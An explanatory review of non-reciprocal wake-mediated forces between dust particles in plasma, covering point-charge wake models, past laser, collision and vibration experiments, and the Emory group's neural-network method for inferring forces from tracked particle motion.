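The first row of the table looks like an ordinary reciprocal pair, but the vertical forces tell against it. Each particle is level with the other and above the other's wake, so each feels a downward pull of

q̃h / (ρ² + h²)^(3/2) = 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.3354³ ≈ 2.0

The direct repulsion is purely horizontal here, so it cannot offset this. The pair as a whole therefore experiences a downward force of 4.0 units, which reciprocal forces could not produce. Each particle's own wake also pulls it down, but that pull exists even when the particle is alone, so it counts as ion drag and not as part of the interaction.

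For a charge of 15,000 electrons, a pull of 2.0 units is 1.0 × 10⁻¹³ newtons, or 1.6% of the weight of a 9.46-micrometre sphere. Such spheres oscillate vertically about 25 times a second in the Emory trap, which is stiff enough that the pull lowers each one by only about 6 micrometres. The Emory network could not detect this force because it infers only horizontal forces.

When *h* is much smaller than *ρ*, the size of the pull depends mainly on the product *q̃h*. This product is 0.075 millimetres in the example and 0.05 to 0.11 millimetres in Banka and colleagues' 13 cases, so the example is more realistic in this respect than its separate values of *q̃* and *h* suggest. *Nonlinear regime of the mode-coupling instability in 2D plasma crystals* (Röcker, Couëdel and colleagues, 2014) gives the product as 0.2 to 0.3 times the spacing between neighbours under typical conditions. For the 0.4-millimetre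 spacing in the paper's crystal, that is 0.08 to 0.12 millimetres.

The pull grows as two particles approach and shrinks as they separate, so a horizontal vibration also shakes them vertically. Shu and colleagues point out that this couples vertical and horizontal oscillations even when the two particles are at the same height.

### Other possible sources of asymmetry

A particle in another's wake collects extra ions and loses some of its negative charge. Block and colleagues measured this loss for two particles aligned vertically in a sheath. They slightly varied the electrode's voltage to make the particles oscillate, and recorded the lower particle's resonance before and after removing the upper one. They calculated from the shift that the lower particle had carried 22% less charge while it was in the wake. When they removed the lower particle instead, the upper one's charge stayed the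 same.

Ludwig and colleagues' simulation gave a much greater loss of charge for an aligned pair, with the lower sphere holding only about 30% as much charge as the upper one. However, their spheres had a radius of 0.156 millimetres, about 33 times that of a typical Emory sphere. When they placed the lower sphere outside the ion focus, its charge changed little.

Charge loss makes the interaction between two particles unequal through the sheath's electric field, which holds each particle up with a force proportional to its charge. When the upper particle moves, the lower one's charge changes, and so does the lift on it. The lower particle has no comparable effect on the upper one. A difference in charge alone would not make the forces between them unequal. In Block and colleagues' experiment, the upper particle affected the lower one's vertical motion 5.5 times as strongly as the reverse.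 Simulations of the ion flow alone gave a ratio of about 1.5, and Block and colleagues attributed the rest to the varying charge. For vertically aligned particles, charge loss can therefore matter more than the wake's direct pull.

The loss of charge could also affect horizontal motion, because an electric field holds the particles near the middle of the trap. With the horizontal trapping frequency from Yu and colleagues' simulation, the inward force on a 0.67-nanogram sphere 3 millimetres from the centre is about 9 × 10⁻¹³ newtons. A 22% loss of charge would reduce this by 2 × 10⁻¹³ newtons, slightly more than the repulsion between two spheres half a millimetre apart. The reduction would look like an outward push, whichever side the other particle was on. This should be rare among particles that move around separately, because one would have to enter the narrow ion focus of another.

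Shadow forces are another possibility. Ions and gas atoms strike particle *i* from all directions, but particle *j* blocks some of them, so *i* is pushed toward *j*. The push from ions depends on how many *j* absorbs and how much momentum *i* receives from those that reach it. The pushes on the two particles are equal if the particles are identical, but can differ if one is larger, because the ratio of ions absorbed to momentum received can change with size. Gas atoms produce a shadow force only if a particle's surface is hotter or colder than the gas, since otherwise they leave the surface with as much momentum as they brought. This force is one-sided if the two particles have different surface temperatures.

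Both shadow forces are weak for the Emory spheres. By a rough estimate, the ion shadow force between two 9.46-micrometre spheres half a millimetre apart is less than a thousandth of their electric repulsion. If the spheres were 30 kelvin hotter than argon at 1 pascal, gas atoms would push them apart with a force about 0.2% of the repulsion. Shadow forces fall off only as the inverse square of distance, so they could dominate at separations of many screening lengths, where the electric repulsion has almost vanished. They also grow faster with particle size than the repulsion. Neither can produce the large asymmetry of the worked example at a few tenths of a millimetre.

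Shu and colleagues consider the 0.04 tesla field of the magnet in the Emory electrode far too weak to change the wake. A strong magnetic field makes ions spiral, which weakens the attraction. At 0.04 tesla, however, an argon ion moving sideways at 500 metres per second follows a circle with a radius of about 5 millimetres, several times the length of the wake.

### What a point charge gets wrong

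The most obvious error in modeling the wake as a point charge is the shape of the potential. Banka and colleagues compared a point charge's potential with the one in their simulation and concluded that the point charge does not represent it accurately. At these low pressures, the wake stretches so far along the flow that no distinct region of positive potential forms below the particle. Such a region does form in simulations of larger dust particles, which focus the ions more strongly. A point charge therefore exaggerates the pull on any particle that comes close to it, and the force there depends heavily on the choice of *b*.

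The model also lets the lower particle's wake pull the upper particle as if the ion stream did not matter. *Interaction between dust grains near a conducting wall* describes the usual view that a wake stays within a cone and affects only particles downstream. Without the wake's pull, the force on the upper particle in the last row of the table would be 3.9 units instead of 3.0, and the forces on the two particles would be even more unequal. The same paper adds that two particles at the same height may attract each other near an electrode.

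Using fixed values of *q̃* and *h* ignores the effect of other particles on a wake. Ludwig and colleagues tested this by comparing the sum of two particles' separately calculated potentials with a simulation of the pair. The peaks of the sum were in the right places, but in supersonic flow the highest peak was overestimated by up to 20% for a diagonal pair and up to 30% for an aligned pair. In subsonic flow, the difference reached 50% close to the particles.

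These errors matter less for the force on the lower particle. *Intergrain forces in low Mach-number plasma wakes* (2012) reports that, in sonic flow, the wake of a single particle predicts that force fairly well. It also finds that, under experimental conditions, wakes are much weaker than linear theory predicts. The error from adding wakes also tends to grow with particle size, and Ludwig and colleagues used very large spheres.

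The model's omissions can still affect the results for many particles over long times. Röcker and colleagues simulated a crystal of 16,384 particles with point-charge wakes and compared it with a real one. The simulated crystal began to melt much as the real one did, but its particles' average energy levelled off at about 8 electronvolts, while the energy in the experiment rose past 20 and kept growing. Röcker and colleagues suspected that a particle's charge and screening length change as it moves through the sheath, which fixed wake charges cannot reproduce.

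## How one-sided forces were measured before

Experiments had found by 1999 that a wake can attract the particle below it, a possibility the point-charge model leaves open. In *Experimental study of the nonreciprocal effective interactions between microparticles*, Lisin, Petrov and colleagues (2020) credit the groups of Takahashi and Melzer with the first attempts to measure wake forces, whose results appeared in 1998 and 1999.

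Both groups pushed particles with lasers. Light exerts a slight pressure on whatever it hits, so a narrow beam can push one particle sideways without pushing its partner. If two particles, one above the other, attracted each other equally, pushing either one would drag the other along. Melzer's group found that the lower particle followed the upper one but not the reverse, so the attraction acted only on the lower particle.

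This attraction was strong enough to bind the two negatively charged particles into what the group called a dust molecule. The group could also switch the net force from attraction to repulsion and back. Such switching is plausible if, as in the worked example, the net force on the lower particle is a small difference between two larger forces.

*Experiments on particle-particle interactions in dusty plasma crystals*, a conference paper from Kiel University, reports that particles in the same horizontal plane repel each other with a screened Coulomb force, while particles at different heights show a net attraction that is non-reciprocal. In an experiment published in 2000, head-on collisions between two spheres at the same height also showed screened repulsion, with no sign of attraction.

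When one particle follows its partner, an experimenter can tell the direction of the force on it. To calculate the force's strength, the experimenter also needs to know how firmly the trap holds each particle, which takes a separate measurement or a model.

### Collisions along a line

A collision lets researchers measure the force between two particles at many separations, instead of the single separation they get when the particles are at rest. Hebner and Riley used collisions this way in the early 2000s, in *Measurement of attractive interactions produced by the ion wakefield in dusty plasmas*. They shaped the electric potential in their chamber so that particles could approach each other along only one line, let them collide slowly, and calculated the forces from the particles' changing positions.

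*Dynamic probe of dust wakefield interactions using constrained collisions* reports a peak attraction of about 100 femtonewtons. This is close to the calculated repulsion of 150 femtonewtons between two particles half a millimetre apart, so the wake's pull is too strong to neglect.

*Structure of the ion wakefield in dusty plasmas* describes collisions between particles of different masses, which float at different heights. As the vertical gap grew, the peak attraction became weaker and the region of altered potential became wider. At the largest gaps, the lower particle settled to one side of the trap's centre instead of directly beneath the upper particle. The point-wake model has a similar limit, with the attraction disappearing at gaps above 0.52 millimetres in the worked example.

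The analysis of these collisions came closest to mapping the force. But Lisin and colleagues point out that it relied on theoretical models of the electric fields and the other forces on the particles. It also estimated only the horizontal pull on the lower particle, not both forces in the pair.

### Two strengths from one trembling pair

Collisions with gas atoms keep even an undisturbed particle moving randomly, and this motion contains information about the forces on the particle. According to *Determination of interaction between a dust particle pair in complex plasmas* (Qiao, Ding and colleagues, 2017), earlier studies of such motion had given only qualitative results about wakes. The group then obtained quantitative results from the motion in *Non-perturbative experiments on plasma-mediated particle interaction and the ion wake potential* (Qiao, Ding and colleagues, 2018).

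Researchers trapped two 8.89-micrometre spheres, one above the other, in a glass box on the electrode, with argon at 5.7 pascals. They filmed the pair from the side for 30 seconds at 250 frames per second. Each sphere behaves like a weight on a spring, and the force between the spheres acts like another spring joining the two weights. If that force is non-reciprocal, the joining spring pulls harder on one sphere than on the other, unlike an ordinary spring.

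In any one direction, such a pair has two natural patterns of vibration. Let σ be the lower sphere's swing divided by the upper one's, with a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. Let *D* be the interaction strength, which is how steeply the force on a sphere changes as the two move relative to each other, divided by the sphere's mass. The two patterns then give

D(lower) / D(upper) = −σ₁σ₂

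If the spheres have equal masses and the forces are reciprocal, the ratio is 1, so the spheres must swing together in one pattern and in opposite directions in the other. At a power of 5.5 watts, Qiao and colleagues found these values:

| Direction | σ₁ | σ₂ | D(lower), per s² | D(upper), per s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 1.21 | −2.13 | 10,124 | 3,941 |
| Horizontal | 1.06 | 4.47 | 7,984 | −1,676 |

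Vertically, the upper sphere acted on the lower one about 2.6 times as strongly as the lower one acted on it. Horizontally, the spheres swung together in both patterns, which is impossible for a reciprocal pair. The two horizontal strengths therefore had opposite signs, and their sizes differed by a factor of nearly five.

Each sphere had a mass of about 0.56 nanograms, so these numbers can be converted to forces. If the lower sphere moved 10 micrometres to the right, the upper sphere pulled it to the left with about 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ newtons, while the lower sphere pushed the upper one to the left with about 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ newtons. Both forces pointed the same way, as they do in an antagonistic pair.

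Qiao and colleagues repeated the measurement at other powers. The gap between the spheres widened from 181 micrometres at 9.83 watts to 616 micrometres at 1.79 watts. The charges, the screening length, the trap and the ion speed changed along with the gap, so the measurements do not show how the force varies with distance under fixed plasma conditions. The group said that it did not aim to map the potential.

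In *Nonlinear response of vertical paired structure in complex plasma*, Ding, Qiao and colleagues drove a vertical pair of particles into oscillations large enough to examine the nonlinear part of the one-sided interaction. Their work was still limited to two particles aligned with the ion flow.

### How a changing charge disturbs the measurement

Lisin and colleagues raised two objections to Qiao's method. One was that it leaves out friction and random kicks. Qiao and colleagues had argued that these do not alter the frequencies or patterns of vibration, but Lisin's group said that leaving them out can cause significant errors when forces are non-reciprocal, even if friction is weak. Lisin's drag measurement for spheres of the same size implies a damping rate of about 8 per second at 5.7 pascals, nearly a quarter of the angular frequency of the slowest horizontal vibration, so friction was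 not especially weak here.

Their other objection was that the method treats the lower sphere's charge as constant, although the charge varies in the upper sphere's wake and so changes the lift on the lower sphere. Using Qiao's value for the vertical strength, a displacement of 4 micrometres changes the force from the upper sphere by about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ newtons, or 0.4% of the lower sphere's weight. A 0.4% change in charge would change the lift by the same amount. Lisin and colleagues likewise estimated that changes of 0.1% to 1% are enough to distort the result.

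The vertical ratio of 2.6 in Qiao's experiment therefore reflects both the force between the spheres and the effect of the changing charge, as Block and colleagues' vertical ratio did. Horizontal ratios largely avoid this problem because the trap exerts no average sideways force on spheres that hang along its central axis.

In their own experiment, Lisin and colleagues used spheres of the same size in a similar glass box, at pressures of 9 to 37 pascals. They calculated how strongly each sphere vibrated at every frequency, did the same for the sum and the difference of the two motions, and fitted all four spectra together. The fit had seven adjustable quantities: two interaction strengths, two trap stiffnesses, two effective temperatures and the friction. The fitted friction was 1.38 ± 0.08 per second per pascal, close to the theoretical value of 1.37, which is a good independent check on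 the fit.

Across gaps from 0.16 to 0.96 millimetres, the upper sphere attracted the lower one horizontally, while the lower one repelled the upper. Models with a weak wake and constant charges predict a smaller vertical strength for the lower sphere than for the upper, but the experiment found a larger one in all but one case. A changing charge could explain this, and would also suggest that the wake's potential peaked between the two spheres rather than below both.

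The experiment measured two interaction strengths, but the group could convert only one into a force. If the lower sphere pushes the upper one straight up with a force *F* across a gap Δ, then moving the upper sphere sideways by a small distance *x* tilts the force, which gains a horizontal component of about *Fx*/Δ. Multiplying the measured horizontal strength by the mass and the gap therefore gives *F*, with an error of 5% to 20% in the models the group tried. The group would have needed a more precise ratio of the two trap stiffnesses to calculate the force on the lower sphere.

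The difference in gas pressure also limits how far these results apply to the Emory experiments. Qiao's and Lisin's groups worked at 5.7 to 37 pascals, while the Emory experiments ran at 0.5 to 1.5 pascals. In Banka and colleagues' simulations, higher pressure increased the wake charge, so the same ratios may not hold at Emory.

### Why unequal particles were hard to compare

Most of these experiments used two particles because any unexplained push on one must then come from the other. In a group of 15, each particle is pushed or pulled by 14 others at once, and an experimenter has to work out how much each of them contributes to its acceleration.

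Small vibrations reveal forces only near the resting positions. In Lisin's experiment, the gap between the spheres typically varied by 1.5% to 2%. Almost any smooth force changes almost linearly with distance over so short a range, so the data give its slope there but not its shape at other distances.

Particles of different sizes pose another problem because they rest at different heights. A 12.8-micrometre sphere has about 2.5 times the mass of a 9.46-micrometre sphere. If charge is proportional to diameter, the larger sphere has only 1.35 times the charge, so it needs an electric field about 1.8 times as strong to hold it up. The smaller sphere oscillates vertically at about 25 cycles per second, which indicates how quickly the lift changes with height. If the field varies linearly and the charge does not depend on height, the larger sphere rests about 0.33 millimetres lower.

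In the worked example, a gap of this size is already enough for the upper particle to attract the lower one. If the larger sphere responds differently from the smaller one, the cause could be its size, the plasma around it or the other sphere's wake. The experimenter cannot swap the spheres' heights to find out which. Changing the power or pressure moves both spheres but also changes the plasma.

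Two spheres of equal size can float side by side, where the horizontal forces between them are reciprocal, or one above the other, where the wake affects them differently. Because the spheres are the same size, neither arrangement shows how size alters the force.

In *Exploring the wake of a dust particle*, a group at Kiel varied the vertical gap between two particles by letting the plasma slowly etch away the lower one, which rose toward the upper one as it lost mass. The group measured the pair's response to small disturbances at a range of gaps. But the lower particle's size changed together with its height, so the group could not separate the effects of the two. Lisin and colleagues also suspect that the lower particle's changing charge explains the unusually large force ratio in this experiment.

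### Earlier machine learning on dust

Researchers had applied machine learning to dust particles before the PNAS paper, but not to measure one-sided forces. In *A machine learning based Bayesian optimization solution to nonlinear responses*, Ding, Matthews and Hyde (2020) studied a single sphere that they shook with an alternating voltage, although Yu and colleagues list the work among studies of two particles. A computer simulated the sphere's response for trial values of the drag, the trap stiffness and other quantities, and used the results so far to choose promising values for the next trial. This reduced the number of trials needed, which mattered because the response curve in one example took 71 simulations for each set of values.

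Their result also shows how much a fitted number can depend on the chosen equation. When the group added a term to the equation for the trap's force, the simulated curve matched the measured one better, but the coefficient of another term rose to about 3.6 times its previous value. A good fit therefore did not guarantee that each part of the equation was right.

In *Extracting Forces from Noisy Dynamics in Dusty Plasmas*, Yu, Cho and Burton (2022) moved from studying single particles to studying pairs. They simulated 400,000 pairs with known forces and added flaws found in real recordings, such as slow drift and a tracking bias that shifts measured positions toward whole pixels. They reduced each simulated recording to 227 numbers, including vibration frequencies, and trained a neural network and a set of decision trees to recover the forces from them. For single particles, a similar method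 was about 1.5 times as accurate as fitting the frequency spectrum. The group checked that method on real particles by displacing one with a magnet, releasing it and watching it settle.

For real pairs, the method gave the force and its slope at the resting separation. Assuming a formula for the force, one can calculate a charge and a screening length from those two numbers. The screening length was 1 to 2 millimetres, and the charges agreed with OML theory. Adding a wake to the formula changed the results by about 10%. The group expected a much larger change for particles at different heights.

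The two spheres in each experiment had the same manufactured size and floated at nearly the same height, and the equations assumed that they repelled each other equally. The method therefore could not detect a one-sided force. Yu, Cho and Burton suggested that noise would matter less in a system of many moving particles, and that researchers might be able to learn the forces from the recorded motion itself, without simulated training data. They called this an open challenge, which the PNAS paper addressed.

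In *Self-sustained rotational dynamics of a dust particle pair in a plasma flow*, Kolotinskii, Lisin and colleagues report experiments and simulations in which a vertical pair begins to rotate spontaneously, without a magnetic field. They study the pair's motion rather than map the force.

*Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma* (2026) seeks the force law from simulated data. Sparse identification starts with a library of possible mathematical terms and keeps the few that best explain the motion. Yu notes in the thesis that such methods perform very well on simulations whose true equations are in the library, but the equations behind a real experiment may not be in it. The 2026 paper also considers PK-4, a dusty-plasma experiment in which the electric field can alternate direction. When it does, wakes form on both sides of each particle, and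 the force along the field should be reciprocal.

### The gap that remained

The direction of the asymmetry was well established before the Emory work. Measurements with laser pushes and with thermal vibrations had both shown that an upper particle attracts a lower one but is not attracted in return. Researchers had also roughly estimated a peak attraction of about 10⁻¹³ newtons and a ratio of nearly five between the horizontal forces in one vertical pair.

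Hebner and Riley's collision experiments traced the attraction over a range of horizontal separations and at several vertical gaps. Shu and colleagues give them too little credit in saying that earlier experiments measured the non-reciprocity, but that its dependence on separation emerged only recently, through machine learning. These experiments had not, however, provided a continuous map of both forces in a pair, over separation and height, for individual particles of unequal size in a single unchanged plasma.

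## How the neural network separates the forces

A continuous map of the forces requires recordings in which the particles keep changing position. The Emory group made five such recordings in argon at 0.75 to 1.20 pascals, each with nine to 18 plastic spheres. The magnet in the electrode kept the spheres circulating through a region about 10 millimetres across and 1 millimetre deep. In a similar recording that Yu describes, the spheres circled about twice a second.

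The network can separate the trap's force from the forces between particles only if the distances between particles change as they circulate. Groups of fewer than about nine particles tended to settle into a crystal that rotated as a whole, so these distances hardly changed. From a recording of such a crystal, the network can't separate the neighbours' outward push from the trap's inward pull. If a particle accelerates inward at 0.2 metres per second squared, the trap might contribute 0.5 inward and the neighbours 0.3 outward, or the trap 0.4 and the neighbours 0.2. In larger groups, a particle passes through the same part of the trap repeatedly with its neighbours at different distances, so the network can separate the two contributions.

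### Tracking the particles

Each sweep of the laser sheet covered about 4 millimetres in about 40 pictures, so successive pictures showed layers of the cloud 0.1 millimetres apart. The sheet was slightly thicker than that, and each particle lit up in several pictures in a row. The group took the centre of each particle's brightness as its position, both within a picture and from one layer to the next. This method locates a particle more finely than the stated horizontal resolution of 50 micrometres, about the width of one pixel.

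Yu had to correct the particles' measured positions. The camera looks down from about half a metre above, so a particle that rises also appears to move slightly away from the centre of the picture. This false shift is about 1 micrometre for a particle 3 millimetres off centre that rises by 0.2 millimetres. Yu removed it with a formula based on the geometry of the camera and the laser. The laser sweep also lights particles at different heights at slightly different moments, so Yu interpolated their positions to a common time.

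The tracking software sometimes confuses two particles that come within about two pixels of each other. This can do more damage than a small error in position, because the model requires each particle to be identified correctly throughout the recording. According to Yu and colleagues, these mistakes hinder the study of large numbers of particles more than computing time does. Close encounters are also when the forces between particles are strongest, so the group could not simply discard them.

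### Three forces and three networks

The model starts from Newton's second law in the horizontal plane. For particle *i*, it is

**a**ᵢ = Σⱼ fᵢⱼ **n**ᵢⱼ + **e**ᵢ − γᵢ**v**ᵢ

where **a**ᵢ is the particle's horizontal acceleration and **v**ᵢ its horizontal velocity. The sum runs over all the other particles. Each contributes a reduced force fᵢⱼ along **n**ᵢⱼ, the horizontal direction from *j* to *i*, so a positive fᵢⱼ is a repulsion. The term **e**ᵢ is the reduced force from the particle's surroundings, which includes the electric field of the trap and the push of the swirling ions. The last term is gas drag, with a coefficient γᵢ for each particle.

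The group used a separate neural network for each of fᵢⱼ, **e**ᵢ and γᵢ instead of assuming formulas for them. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. With enough neurons, such a network can approximate almost any smooth function.

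| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | *ρ*, *z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ, *s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ | three, with 32 neurons each | *ρ*fᵢⱼ |
| Environment | *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ | three, with 16 neurons each | two components of **e**ᵢ |
| Drag | *s*ᵢ | two, with 16 neurons each | γᵢ |

The inputs *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the particle's horizontal coordinates. The size identifier *s*ᵢ is the particle's average height over the whole recording. The group used it in place of the mass, which they did not know, because heavier particles float lower on average. A change in the plasma would shift every particle's height, so the identifier works only within one recording, and the group trained new networks for each experiment.

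Height and identifier are both in millimetres but carry different information. The height *z*ᵢ gives a particle's position in the sheath at a given moment, and so the plasma conditions around it. The identifier distinguishes a light particle that has dipped from a heavy one at its usual level. The networks can separate the effects of size and height only because the particles move up and down enough for particles of different sizes to reach some of the same heights.

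The interaction network outputs the force multiplied by the separation because this product varies less than the force itself. An unscreened repulsion becomes 16 times as strong when the separation shrinks from 1.2 to 0.3 millimetres, but the product becomes only four times as large.

The three networks together have about 3,300 adjustable numbers, about 2,300 of them in the interaction network. The recording of 15 particles lasted 49.4 seconds, long enough for more than 18,000 acceleration measurements that do not overlap in time. The exact design matters little. Yu first tried 64 neurons per layer in the interaction network and found that 32 worked as well and ran faster. In the other two networks, a typing error replaced the neuron function Yu intended with a different one, but the intended function performed no better.

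### How the data tell the forces apart

Because each network has different inputs, the fit can assign a force to one and not another. Suppose a particle passes through the same point twice at the same velocity, once with a neighbour 0.4 millimetres away and once with that neighbour 1.2 millimetres away. The environment and drag terms are the same both times, so any difference in acceleration must come from the neighbour. If the particle and its neighbours are in the same places but the particle's velocity differs, the difference in acceleration comes from drag. Exact repeats never occur, but the networks have to fit thousands of near-repeats at once with the same smooth functions.

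An error in the environment network could still cancel one kind of error in the interaction network. If each of *N* particles repelled every other with a reduced force *kρ*, which grows with distance, the pushes on particle *i* would add up to *Nk* times its displacement from the group's average position. If that average position stayed still, the total would depend only on where particle *i* was, and a weaker trap would have the same effect. The two can be distinguished only when the whole group sways.

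Real dust repulsion weakens with distance, so the networks are unlikely to attribute all of it to the trap. A small error of this kind would matter most at large separations, where the true force is weak. Yu says the model is accurate enough to infer the interaction only below 1.2 millimetres. Training also penalizes large weights, which discourages large false forces that cancel each other.

### What the group built in

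The most important assumption in the equation of motion is that forces are pairwise, meaning the force between two particles does not depend on where a third one is. In a 2023 conference abstract, Yu and Burton reported that the model fails in some regimes where the force depends on many particles together. Yu expects this in clouds of thousands of particles, which hold enough charge to alter the plasma. The effect may not be entirely negligible even in the Emory experiments. Fifteen particles with 15,000 surplus electrons each, spread over the region they explored, hold about 4% to 11% as much charge per unit volume as the free electrons.

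The model also requires each horizontal force between particles to point along the horizontal line joining them. This is correct if each ion wake hangs directly below its particle. If the swirling ion flow tilted the wakes, part of the force would point sideways. A particle that lost charge in another's wake would also be pushed away from the centre of the trap, rather than along the line joining the two particles. The interaction network could not represent either of these forces, and the environment network could not because its inputs do not include the other particles' positions. Both forces would remain as errors in the fit.

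Drag is proportional to velocity, and its coefficient is the same everywhere in the chamber. Here theory gives strong support. Epstein's law, the standard formula for a small sphere in thin gas, gives

γ = 12.2 *P* / *d*

per second for the Emory spheres, with the pressure *P* in pascals and the diameter *d* in micrometres. At 1 pascal, γ is about 1.3 per second for a 9.46-micrometre sphere, so drag alone would slow it to about a quarter of its speed in one second. The drag network does not contain this formula. It has to find a coefficient for each particle from the recorded motion.

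The only horizontal information the interaction network receives is the distance between two particles. A pair therefore interacts in the same way near the centre of the trap as near its edge, and in every horizontal direction. The group did not impose the same symmetry vertically. The network receives each particle's height, so two particles 0.1 millimetres apart in height can interact differently deep in the sheath than near its upper boundary.

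### What the group left open

The group did not require forces to be reciprocal. It ran the interaction network twice for each pair of particles, entering *i*'s height and identifier first to calculate the force on *i*, and *j*'s first to calculate the force on *j*. If the heights differ, the two runs have different inputs, and nothing in the network makes their outputs match, so one force can be repulsive and the other attractive.

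If two particles have the same height and the same identifier, swapping them changes nothing, so the network must give equal forces, as Yu acknowledges in the thesis. The reciprocity that the group reports for two nearly identical particles at a shared height, with identifiers of 0.234 and 0.232 millimetres, is therefore mostly a consequence of the network's design. The result for two unequal spheres is more informative because their identifiers differed by about 0.29 millimetres, so the network could have given them force curves of quite different shapes. The curves coincided after the group multiplied one by 2.6.

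The group also did not build energy conservation into the model. The environment network outputs the two force components directly instead of deriving them from a potential energy, so it can represent the non-conservative force from the swirling ions.

In Emory University's *A new theoretical framework to unravel mysteries about many-body systems* (2025), Burton said that the method is "not a black box". Yu's thesis lists the black-box nature of neural networks among their inherent shortcomings, but argues that independent checks can make up for it. Burton's description fits the structure of the model, in which each network outputs a physical quantity, either a force or a drag coefficient. It fits the inside of the networks less well, because the interaction network produces curves and nobody can read a force law from its 2,300 numbers.

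### Why individual particles matter

Other methods for inferring forces from motion usually treat all particles as identical. Yu mentions graph neural networks, which represent particles as points joined by links, and underdamped Langevin inference, a statistical method for noisy motion. Both can recover complicated forces from experimental data. In 2024, Yu wrote that the group knew of no other force-inference method that could treat particles as individuals.

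If a model treated the Emory particles as identical and the force depended only on the distance between them, the force would be the same for both members of every pair, which would rule out non-reciprocity. Adding the particles' heights as inputs would remove that restriction, but a model without particle identifiers could then incorrectly fit the heavier particle's smaller acceleration as an effect of its lower position in the wake.

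### Averaging away the noise

Calculating acceleration from recorded positions magnifies tracking errors. The simplest method compares three successive positions, which are 5 milliseconds apart in these recordings. If each position is wrong by 5 micrometres, the error the group assumed in its simulations, the calculated acceleration is wrong by about 0.5 metres per second squared. In the earlier example of two particles half a millimetre apart, the repulsion accelerates a 0.67-nanogram sphere at only about 0.2 metres per second squared, so the error would hide it.

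The group avoided this with a technique known as the weak form of the equation. Instead of requiring the equation to hold at each moment, the weak form requires it to hold on average over a short window of time. The window here is 80 milliseconds long. With time *t* measured from its centre in units of 40 milliseconds, it runs from −1 to 1, and each moment in it has a weight proportional to

w(t) = (1 − t²)²

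The weight is largest in the middle and falls smoothly to zero at both ends. Its first and second derivatives are

ẇ = −4t(1 − t²) and ẅ = 4(3t² − 1)

Let *x* be one horizontal coordinate of a particle, so that ẋ is its velocity and ẍ its acceleration. Integrating the weighted acceleration by parts twice gives

∫wẍ dt = [wẋ] − ∫ẇẋ dt = [wẋ] − [ẇx] + ∫ẅx dt

The brackets stand for the difference between the values at the two ends of the window. Both w and ẇ are zero there, so the brackets vanish, leaving

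∫wẍ dt = ∫ẅx dt = 4∫(3t² − 1)x dt

The right-hand side contains only positions. It subtracts those near the middle of the window from those near the ends, which measures how much the path bends. A single integration by parts removes the velocity from the drag term in the same way:

∫wẋ dt = −∫ẇx dt = 4∫t(1 − t²)x dt

If *F* is the combined reduced force from the neighbours and the environment along *x*, the equation that the networks have to satisfy becomes

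∫wF dt + γ∫ẇx dt = ∫ẅx dt

No derivative of the measured positions remains. All the differentiation falls on w, whose derivatives are known exactly.

With the same 5-micrometre errors, the weighted average gives an acceleration error of about 0.005 metres per second squared, about 90 times smaller than before. Most of the improvement comes from the length of the window. Comparing three positions 40 milliseconds apart would reduce the error almost as much, but the result would be accurate only if the acceleration hardly changed during the window. The weak form does not need the acceleration to stay nearly constant, because it calculates the networks' forces at each recorded moment and averages them with the same weights as the acceleration.

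The window is also why the group inferred only horizontal forces. A particle in the trap bobs about 25 times a second, so it completes two full cycles in the 80-millisecond window, and the weighted average would remove about 97% of its vertical acceleration. A shorter window would preserve more of the acceleration but would contain too few positions at 200 sweeps a second. To extend the method to vertical forces, Yu proposed using a newer camera that can take up to 20,000 pictures a second, which would allow 500 sweeps a second.

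### Training and testing

Training adjusts all three networks together to reduce the mismatch between the two sides of the averaged equation. This stage uses no simulated data. The penalty for small mismatches grows with the square of the mismatch, as in an ordinary least-squares fit. Beyond a quarter of the typical acceleration, the penalty grows only in proportion to the mismatch, which keeps an occasional tracking mistake from dominating the result.

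The group divided each recording into ten consecutive sections and trained ten versions of the model. Each version was trained on nine sections and tested on how well it predicted the accelerations in the remaining one. This procedure, ten-fold cross-validation, guards against a model that only memorizes its training data. It would also reveal whether the plasma drifted during the recording, because forces inferred from some sections would then predict the accelerations in others poorly. For the 15-particle experiment, each test section lasted 4.94 seconds.

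The held-out section contains the same particles in the same plasma as the training section, so a systematic error throughout the recording would affect both, and the test could miss it. The error bars in the paper show how much the ten versions disagree. Yu and colleagues note that these error bars also leave out any bias that all ten share.

Training typically took two to three hours on a desktop computer. The time grows with the square of the number of particles, because the interaction network has to run for every ordered pair at each moment. There are 72 such pairs among nine particles and 306 among 18. Ignoring distant pairs would make the time grow only in proportion to the number of particles, but would make the results somewhat less accurate.

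### What an R² above 0.99 means

The group measured the quality of the fit on the test sections with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared accelerations)

using the weighted averages for both. In the table, the horizontal and vertical spreads are the standard deviations of the particles' positions, averaged over all particles in the experiment. The last column is √(1 − R²), which the paper's supplement gives as the average percentage error.

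| Particles | Pressure (Pa) | Horizontal spread (mm) | Vertical spread (mm) | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.060 | 0.9949 | 7.1% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.10 | 0.9921 | 8.9% |
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 0.082 | 0.9912 | 9.4% |
| 15 | 0.75 | 2.24 | 0.12 | 0.9919 | 9.0% |
| 18 | 1.20 | 1.38 | 0.033 | 0.9963 | 6.1% |

Nemenman's phrase "more than 99%" accuracy is misleading because R² uses squared errors, so an error of 10% lowers it by only 0.01. The predicted accelerations are typically off by 6% to 9% of the typical acceleration, not by less than 1%. Yu and Burton correctly wrote of 99% of the variance in their 2023 abstract. An error below 10% is still a very good result for up to 18 interacting particles in a plasma whose properties are hard to measure.

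Tracking errors probably account for only part of the mismatch. In the group's simulation, which included 5-micrometre tracking errors, R² reached 0.9989, equivalent to a typical error of 3.3%. The larger errors in the experiments could come from worse tracking, changes in the plasma or forces missing from the model.

A higher R² does not mean that an experiment provides more information about non-reciprocal forces. The two highest scores come from the experiments with 18 and nine particles, in which the particles moved least vertically. With less vertical motion, there is less variation for the networks to fit, but also less information about how the forces depend on height.

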